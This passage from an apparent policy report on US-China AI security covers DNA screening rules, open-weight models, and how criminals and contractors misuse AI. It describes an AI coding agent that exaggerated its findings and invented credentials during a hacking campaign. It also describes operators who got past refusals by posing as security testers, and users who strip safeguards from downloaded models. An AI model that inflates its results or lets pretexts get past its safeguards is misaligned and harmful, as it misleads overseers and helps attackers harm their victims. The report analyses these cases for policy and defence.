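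The White House finally published a new policy on 5 November. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

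The earlier framework relied largely on companies' own assurances. Now a scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary practice to verification but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

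The policy does not cover private buyers. Some companies will screen everyone because one system is simpler, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In a June 2026 letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers asked Congress to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

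Two bills before Congress would move towards that. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA companies screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Members of the House introduced a separate bill, H.R. 10197, in August. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to merge them into one law that also covers sales to foreign customers.

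### Chinese rules and shared standards

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, has a chapter on bioterrorism and biological weapons. The law requires buyers to register equipment and biological agents that are on an official control list, and forbids individuals to buy or keep them. Beijing could bring benchtop DNA synthesizers under these rules by adding them to the list. The law does not itself explain how a company should screen an order for DNA.

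Chinese rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require a second review by experts for some high-risk work, including the creation of new species that could greatly affect health or the environment. Someone working outside an institution could avoid this review of the project and still face screening when ordering synthetic DNA.

Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) find in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that published rules on synthesis screening are uneven across Asia, and they warn against treating the region's countries alike. Their survey does not establish what Chinese regulators ask of companies in practice, because regulators can also use licences or unpublished instructions.

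American and Chinese companies already share one standard. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has a voluntary protocol for checking both sequences and customers. Its members have included Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) and Twist Bioscience from the United States, and BGI and GenScript, which have large operations in China. Staff from IDT and Twist helped run the tests of AI-designed proteins.

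Wheeler, Carter and colleagues wrote in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that the group represented most of the world market, but that no country legally required screening. Members promise to follow the protocol, but membership doesn't show how well a company's software or staff would do in a surprise test.

| Rule or standard | Who follows it | What it requires |
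|---|---|---|
| American policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Certified suppliers and tested software, phased in by October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Nobody yet; it would bind DNA companies | Checks on all orders and customers |
| China's Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Institutions and individuals in China | Registration of listed equipment and agents |
| IGSC protocol | Member companies, by choice | Checks on sequences and customers |
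| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Companies that adopt it | Biosecurity screening as part of a wider standard for making genes |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Scientists and institutions, by choice | Ten general principles of responsible conduct |

The standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may be the most useful starting point for the two governments, because each could write it into its own rules without adopting the other's. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning American requirements with ISO standards, though mainly to extend the reach of those requirements abroad.

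The Tianjin guidelines are a good sign for cooperation. Scholars at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins wrote them with an international network of science academies, and Beijing has promoted them. The guidelines do not specify which orders a DNA company should refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its Chinese partner have since gone further by calling for mandatory checks on orders and customers.

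### What the two systems would have to share

To harmonise their rules, the two governments would first need to agree on which sequences companies should block. Agreeing on sequences from notorious pathogens should be fairly easy. Agreeing on sequences that are dangerous because of their function is harder, since a detailed list of them could help someone choose a weapon.

They could keep such a list secret and still compare results. A trusted body could hold a set of test sequences, send them to companies in both countries and report only how many each company caught. Wittmann and colleagues provide a partial model. They did not publish their most sensitive data, but let researchers apply for it through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Washington and Beijing would both have to trust whoever held the tests, because a leak would show attackers what the software misses.

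Agreeing on how to check customers would be more delicate. Suppose a laboratory in Wuhan orders part of a dangerous virus from a company in California. The company can confirm that the laboratory exists but may not be able to tell whether the person ordering works there or whether anyone has approved the project. A Chinese company would have the same trouble with a start-up in Texas. Each government could name an office that answers both questions quickly, and the company could still refuse the order.

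The two countries would also need a way to warn each other about refused orders, because a customer refused by one company can try another. The new American policy requires approved screening services to report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, but those reports don't warn suppliers in China. A warning could describe the sequence without naming the customer, much like the pattern-sharing proposed for chatbots. Even without a name, an order can reveal what a laboratory is working on, so the countries should share warnings only about orders that a trained reviewer has refused, not every order that the software flags.

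The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of DNA companies will screen orders, 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and an attacker will find it hard to tell which companies might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The last aim matters a great deal. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised a particular order, the order would be recognised 72% of the time if the buyer chose a company at random, but never if he knew which companies did not screen and bought from one of them.

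This is difficult to combine with the American policy. Scientists have to know which suppliers the government has certified, but an attacker could use the same list to guess which suppliers don't screen. A company that isn't on the list may still screen carefully, so the guess could be wrong. The surest way to make the list useless to attackers is to require every supplier to screen.

Cost also matters, although the checks need not be expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for customer checks on longer pieces of DNA, but also calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. A company that screens orders also loses time on false alarms and may lose customers to a rival that does not screen. If both countries required the same checks, neither country's companies could undercut the other's by skipping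 them.

### Restrictions on Chinese biotechnology

Some Americans think Washington can get Chinese companies to screen orders without negotiating. Hopkins argues that if the United States requires everyone who sells synthetic DNA there to screen orders, foreign companies may do so to keep their American customers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* applies this argument to Chinese DNA makers. The argument is plausible for exporters, but a Chinese company that sells only at home would have no reason to change.

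American trade policy is also weakening that incentive. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, will bar federal agencies from buying equipment or services from certain foreign "biotechnology companies of concern" or funding the use of such equipment or services through grants. The government's budget office is due to publish its first list of these companies by 18 December 2026, but the bans may not begin until mid to late 2028, and some existing arrangements could continue until about 2033, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

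The American screening policy and the BIOSECURE Act both work through federal money. A Chinese DNA maker that spent heavily on meeting NIST's standards could still lose its federally funded customers if Washington put it on the act's list. The final law names no companies, but an earlier version of the bill named BGI, which has belonged to the IGSC. Washington may have good reasons not to trust such a company with genetic data or to worry about its links to the Chinese military, but those reasons have little to do with whether it would sell a pathogen's genes to a terrorist.

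WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contractor that does research and manufacturing for drug companies, earned about two-thirds of its revenue from American customers in early 2025. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it and the gene-sequencing company Novogene to a list of alleged Chinese military companies. WuXi AppTec sued, and the Pentagon removed it in November to comply with a preliminary court order, though the Pentagon can list it again. Given this uncertainty, a Chinese manager might reasonably doubt that better screening would protect sales in the United States.

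Other restrictions make joint technical work harder. In October the US Treasury proposed a ban on certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology. A federal research policy of July 2026 prohibits some collaborations involving designated countries, institutions or people of concern, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Officials could still compare screening rules, and companies could take the same blind test separately. A joint laboratory study of whether AI-designed toxins work would be much harder to approve, and would be a bad first project even if it were approved.

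Washington could reduce the conflict by letting a Chinese company qualify for screening certification even if other laws bar it from federal work. Certification would give private customers, including those in other countries, a reason to choose the company over a competitor that doesn't screen. It would not give the company access to American genetic data or government contracts.

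## Models that anyone can download

Most hacking has no checkpoint like the one at a DNA company that screens orders. A gang that runs a model on its own computers doesn't need an account with any AI company, so it can ignore any agreement between Washington and Beijing on how those companies treat their customers. Chinese companies have published the weights of some very capable models, and some American companies publish weights too.

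### What a company gives up

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban customers and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all of these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model may still refuse some requests because the company trained it to, but a user with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that users can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model.

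Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing a model's weights after release has no practical effect because copies stay online. The same thing happened in October 2026 with ARTEX, a program that lets an AI model carry out hacking tasks. Its developer withdrew the code because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

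A downloaded model is therefore the third source that undermines a shared minimum standard. It may also be worse than the earlier worked example assumed. The third source in that example still refused or failed nine times out of ten, but a user who has removed a model's safeguards is limited only by what the model can do.

If the two governments agreed in January 2027 that no company would publish anything more capable than the best open model of that month, any criminal could still keep a copy of that model. The agreement would start to help later, as developers built more dangerous models and kept them on their own servers. A later agreement would let everyone keep a more capable model.

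### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its estimate combines many tests of general ability.

AISI tested only hacking. In July it published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually take an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that the open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

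The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek did not get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks.

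The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer delay, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The tests DeepSeek chose had put the model only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, so developers can't prepare a model for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

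CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but it committed itself to its tests before it saw the results.

| Tester | What it compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |

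It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow for hacking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

AISI also warns that its figures don't predict when open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not matched the leading American models by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code by exploiting about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole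 simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, which suggests that it could attack a small, badly defended company by itself once given a way in.

### How well Chinese models refuse

In September 2025 the US agency NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals. The American models it tested complied with 8%. All of these models are now more than a year old.

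More recent tests suggest the same. Kimi K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than Western models in an April 2026 evaluation, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. That finding does not show how useful the model's answers would have been to an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it usually complied after the testers asked only a few more times. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards let it try to write exploits. That test can't show whether American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do.

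Better refusals would still be worthwhile, because many users never alter a model. The man in Vienna who asked ChatGPT about explosives might not have known how. Refusals are much less useful against a hacker who can retrain the model, and the months of delay matter more in stopping him.

### Why companies publish weights

Chinese companies use open weights to win customers. A foreign company that won't send its data to Beijing can still run a Chinese model on its own computers, adapt it and pay only for the computing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that open release encourages innovation in China and lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence. With some government funding, the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

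Beijing gains influence from open models, and has presented them as something it shares with the world. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about risk, security and control. Webster reads the speech as an attempt to have both openness and control, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

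Washington supports open models too. "We support open-source AI and the innovation it unlocks," Bessent wrote in July, in a post warning Chinese companies against copying American models (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss model, though it and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed. Washington's support for open models makes it awkward to ask Beijing for a general ban on open weights. A limit on models above some level of hacking or biological capability would be easier to defend and would affect companies in both countries.

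People in Washington have also discussed banning Chinese models in the United States. A ban would inconvenience American companies that rely on them but would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy.

### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

In November Bessent started to blame Chinese models for attacks. On 12 November he said at the Heritage Foundation that a Chinese model was behind the hack that shut down refrigerators in French supermarkets. Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, reported that he called Chinese models dangerous because they lacked guardrails. On 20 November he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

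The published evidence does not support Bessent's claim about the supermarkets. Three days before his speech, French officials had blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They cited traces of Farsi, the computers the attackers used and similarities to the unit's earlier hacks, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The reported findings mention a Chinese-made tool that the hackers used to search the internet for refrigeration units (UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*), but no AI model. Bessent may have confused the two, or he may have seen secret intelligence. But experts thought the attack looked easy, and some of the refrigerators were obsolete or ran outdated software, so the hackers may not have needed AI.

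His broader claim has more support. In October the security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese-linked espionage group using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group ran it mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify. TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and fairly capable and has weak safeguards.

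But Bessent was wrong to say "any" attack. ARTEX can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the thief who used ARTEX to steal customer data from South Korean banks that autumn relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used Grok 4.6, an American model. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* describes a Chinese hacking-software company that used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models.

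Nobody has a reliable count of how many attacks used each model. Investigators often can't tell which model a hacker used, and TeamT5's examples come from Chinese hackers, who may simply prefer Chinese products. Still, DeepSeek seems to be a favourite, and TeamT5 cites its weak safeguards as one reason.

Beijing does not seem to have answered Bessent officially. In Yin's article for the state-run Global Times, the academic Hu Qimu complained that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence, which was a fair point about the supermarkets. On 4 November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had responded to a similar British warning. She accused Britain of using cyberattacks as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI, but also called the risk of AI-assisted hacking a challenge for every country, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded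 ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She wanted new rules made through the United Nations, which Trump is unlikely to accept.

### China starts to hold models back

Beijing had already begun discussing restrictions in the summer, when the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The aim was to protect national security and keep control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

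In October the ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that companies were already changing what they released. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Bessent complained about missing guardrails in the same month.

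Some of this was done for reasons other than safety. By April, Alibaba had already kept a top model closed, apparently for business reasons. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset to keep from other countries. An export ban would also leave the models available to criminals inside China. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the outflow of models but is not doing so now.

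Publishing a model's weights online makes them available abroad, so a strictly enforced Chinese export ban could stop a company from publishing its most capable hacking model. Terrorists outside China would then find that model harder to get, even if Beijing's main aim was to keep it from Washington. The two governments can evidently move in the same direction on this without an agreement, but Beijing could reverse the ban whenever doing so served its interests.

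### What could reduce the danger

**Testing before release.** AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. Outsiders can therefore test some models before release without a diplomatic agreement. Moonshot later released the weights anyway, and nothing in the findings obliged it to wait. In May CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). Chinese companies would be reluctant to give an American agency an unreleased model, but a Chinese laboratory could run the same tests. It would have to remove the safeguards first, as an attacker would. Legitimate users would lose little beyond having to wait for the model, unless the results led the company to withhold the weights.

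**Delaying release.** AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If that gap were four months, waiting another three would lengthen it to seven. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, reviewing its security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Delay disadvantages people who need to run a model privately, and the company, which may lose them to a competitor that releases sooner. It achieves nothing if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Delay also works better against hacking than against biological misuse, because a software company can use three months to repair a flaw, but there is no equivalent repair for people's vulnerability to a new virus.

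China's Framework 2.0 recommends removing dangerous material from training data, which still works after a user has removed a model's safeguards. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on hacking was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. A skilled enough user can still give the model the missing documents or train it on them. No independent test seems to have shown whether Tencent and Moonshot left such material out or only trained their finished models to withhold it, which would be easier to undo.

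Restricting what a model knows hinders legitimate users more in some subjects than in others. Few people need a chatbot's help with dangerous viruses, but much of the material that teaches a thief to break into a bank's network also teaches the bank's security staff to defend it. Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models are better at defence, so skill at defence may be partly separable from skill at attack.

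**Limits on hosting.** The largest open models are impractical to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. The cybersecurity firm TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3 and thought it was too expensive for hackers. Anyone who wants to use such a model will probably rent computers. Governments could require the companies that rent them out to check their customers and cut off those who attack others.

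Neither government appears to have proposed this for open models. It would miss smaller models such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which the thief in South Korea mainly used. It would also weaken one of the main advantages of open weights. A hospital may choose an open model so that no outsider can read its patients' records, but a hosting company that watched for misuse might have to read some of them.

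Repairing a security flaw works whichever model an attacker uses, and it doesn't restrict people who use open models lawfully. The equipment's owners have to pay for the repairs, and many are slow to do so. After the French attacks, China's Ministry of State Security advised people to use strong passwords, keep industrial controls off outside networks where possible and turn off unnecessary remote access. American agencies told operators to take refrigeration controllers off the internet, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026).

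The two governments were therefore giving much the same advice about the same attack while Bessent was blaming a Chinese model for it. They could share such advice, and warnings about flaws in widely used software, without settling whose models are more dangerous. The veterans in Kimmel's survey also thought that fixing open-source software was one of the most feasible topics for talks. The nearest equivalent for biological weapons is DNA screening, which becomes more important with every capable model a company publishes.

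## Hackers for hire and the reports that name them

An agreement about non-state actors has to separate criminals from people who work for a government, and some of the best-documented Chinese hackers have been both. A warning about a security flaw doesn't require that distinction, because it is useful whoever the attacker is.

### Break in first, find a buyer later

i-Soon, a Chinese security company, became notorious in February 2024, when someone put a large set of its internal files online. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, over hacking between about 2016 and 2023.

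The Justice Department (2025) alleges that the company earned tens of millions of dollars. Sometimes a government agency told it whom to hack, and it charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it got into. At other times its staff broke in without orders, then offered the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and state security ministries. It also trained police officers to hack for themselves. Its targets included the foreign ministries of India, Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan, several American news organisations and the New York State Assembly.

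Because the hackers worked on speculation, they attacked many people in whom no agency had shown interest. Prosecutors say that when Beijing didn't want the data, hackers in this trade sold it to other buyers, and that they left their victims' computers open to further attacks. A court may never test these allegations, because all the defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

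Prosecutors separately charged two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, who allegedly hacked for profit and sold to various customers, only some of whom were connected to the Chinese government or military. Zhou used i-Soon to sell some of what Yin stole. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Yin told a colleague he wanted to "break into a big target" and make enough money to buy a car. Prosecutors also link Yin to a late 2024 hack of the US Treasury, which now leads the American side in the AI talks.

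### From criminal to officer

Ordinary criminals hack for money, and their government would arrest them if it could. Tolerated criminals also hack for money, but their government knows about them and leaves them alone, perhaps because their victims are abroad. Contractors sell their work to a government agency, while officers are on the agency's staff.

Labels such as "state hacker" and "criminal" fit a particular job better than a person or a company, because the same person can move along this range within a week. An i-Soon employee who broke into a ministry on a police bureau's orders was acting for the state. If he broke into a newspaper the next day hoping to find a buyer for its data, he was closer to a criminal, at least until a bureau paid for it.

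Washington's own reward offers show how hard it is to separate state hackers from criminals. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the i-Soon defendants under a programme aimed at people who hack for foreign governments. It offered up to $2 million each for Yin and Zhou under a programme against transnational organised crime, yet some of the data they stole allegedly went through i-Soon, whose main customers were government agencies.

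Qi's remark that the state and non-state worlds are not insulated from each other therefore applies to hackers as well as to the companies and researchers he had in mind. Beijing could do a lot to curb speculative hacking without a treaty by refusing to buy stolen data.

### What evidence places someone on the range

Investigators often begin with accounts and servers. In the Treasury case, prosecutors say the intruders used servers rented under an account that Yin and his associates had set up. This kind of evidence can identify a hacker, but it doesn't show who his customer was.

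The choice of targets may help with that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person writing in Chinese who used the company's model, Claude, to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. This person looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, who would be hard to pressure without help from the Chinese security services. The same person drafted bids for government surveillance contracts. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that this was probably the work of a contractor rather than a security agency acting directly. It had medium confidence in a similar judgement about an operation that monitored dissidents.

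The most useful evidence would be an order, a payment or a message between the hacker and an agency. An AI company rarely sees any of these, although one user told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Investigators also used to look at an attacker's skill, tending to associate elaborate attacks with governments and crude ones with amateurs, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) explains. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable sign because AI can do much of the work that once required a team.

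Anthropic identified two members of a hacking group in the Chinese city of Changsha as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations around the world, and in one month one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws that nobody had reported before. It also collected public material on foreign armed forces, which a state intelligence service might want.

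Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't identify a customer. It says the group's hands-on hacking was all against victims in China, which seems odd if the group was working for Chinese intelligence. But the account isn't entirely consistent, since Anthropic also describes the group taking citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The students may have been working for someone, hoping to sell what they found, or building experience for job interviews, and the published facts fit all three.

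Beijing uses similar reasoning about American agencies. It bases its accusation that the United States hacked Chen Zhi's bitcoin on the thief's unusual patience and on where the coins ended up. An American investigator would probably find such evidence suggestive if it pointed to Beijing. But it doesn't identify a hacker or an order from an agency, so it is weaker than the evidence American prosecutors say they have against Yin.

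### The campaign called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and named the group GTG-1002. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded.

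Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work by itself. But it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

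Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The company described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and saw signs that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams. These observations fit a government agency or a large contractor but do not point to China in particular, and Anthropic did not publish the evidence that did.

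Outsiders can't check the attribution. The hackers mostly used freely available security tools, so other investigators had little custom software to compare with earlier Chinese attacks. Anthropic may have had convincing account records and kept them private to avoid showing the group how it was caught. But it published technical traces from several of the cases in its 2026 report.

Anthropic's later findings also make the judgement harder to assess. Its view that skill no longer identifies a state weakens the case for state sponsorship if the company relied partly on how skilled and organised GTG-1002 was, but not if it relied on logins or payments. In September 2026 it described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than "high confidence", though this may just be looser wording.

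Even if the attribution is right, "state-sponsored" could mean either a contractor or a government officer. Washington would need to know which it was dealing with before deciding what to tell Beijing.

### How many of the cases are Chinese

Developers choose which cases to publish, so such reports don't necessarily show what share of AI misuse comes from China, though readers could easily get the impression that most of it does. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking, and only a small fraction of them appear in its case studies. The company warns that the cases in the 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

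China's share of the cases also varies widely by subject. Anthropic names six groups in the hacking section of its 2026 report, and only the one in Changsha is Chinese. It describes nine campaigns to influence public opinion and lists none as originating in China. But at least four of the surveillance cases are Chinese, as are all seven AI laboratories it accuses of copying its models. The announcement of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) highlighted an extortion scheme, a North Korean employment fraud and the sale of ransomware.

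A company's findings also depend on where it looks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so anyone who uses it there is already breaking the rules, and the company may ask the owner of a suspicious account to prove their identity. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the count. Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a model, 200 of them in China. The company watches for users in China, so it catches half of the misusers there but only a tenth of those elsewhere. It would then know of 100 cases in China and 80 elsewhere, so China would account for 56% of known cases but only 20% of all cases.

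OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse too, but each company sees only what people do with its own products. Adding the reports together would not produce a reliable total for any country, because a Chinese criminal who uses DeepSeek, for example, would not appear in any of them.

The reports are much better evidence that particular kinds of misuse occur than of China's share of AI-enabled hacking. A Chinese official could reasonably reject a claim about that share and still want to know about the students in Changsha.

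### The accusation that Chinese laboratories copied American models

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models because it is a cheap way to make a small model more capable. Anthropic objects to laboratories secretly doing it with Claude, and accuses seven Chinese laboratories of this, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (which sells its models abroad as Z.ai).

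Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. The laboratories allegedly got access through resellers who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Others were building a system for a Chinese city's police. If Anthropic is right, the two laboratories sent sensitive Chinese security data to an American company, and Beijing has its own reason to be angry with them.

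In the same week as Anthropic's report, three American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" copying, CyberScoop reported. In June the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3, according to The Jerusalem Post. That doesn't quite match what Anthropic published. Its account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus, a different line of models, and it describes Zhipu as the laboratory that targeted Fable. Kratsios may have had other information.

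The dispute over copying is partly commercial, since Anthropic loses some of its lead if competitors can reproduce its work cheaply. But copying could also affect what terrorists and criminals can do. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a copy. It also says that in its own experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. Several of the accused laboratories publish their models' weights, so anyone could then download the resulting model.

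Zhipu's alleged behaviour looks like safety arbitrage by a company. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted to copy hacking skills, found Fable's safeguards too much trouble, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Washington had planned to raise the copying in September's talks, but it does not appear in the quoted lines on AI from that month's summit. The two governments agreed to an incident channel despite the dispute.

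It could do more damage to cooperation between companies. Under the proposal that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves, Anthropic might have to tell Moonshot how criminals bypass Claude's safeguards while also accusing Moonshot of bypassing them.

The resellers create another conflict of interest. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps charged their American users for messages and told them that everyone they met was human. Both governments could treat this as ordinary fraud, but the studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers, as the laboratories allegedly did. If Beijing shut down the resellers, it would hinder the fraudsters but also cut off some of its leading AI companies from a model they are accused of copying.

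### One incident, three possible findings

Imagine that an American AI company sees a customer in Hangzhou using its model to steal records from a payroll firm in Texas and a parcel firm in Guangdong. The United States and China have set up a reporting scheme based on Chan's proposal to share information about malicious users. The company bans the account and sends the login addresses and a description of the activity to an office in Washington. That office can forward both to its counterpart in Beijing, which is supposed to investigate and report back.

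| Who the customer turns out to be | What Washington would probably send | What Beijing would probably do | Where the scheme stops |
|---|---|---|---|
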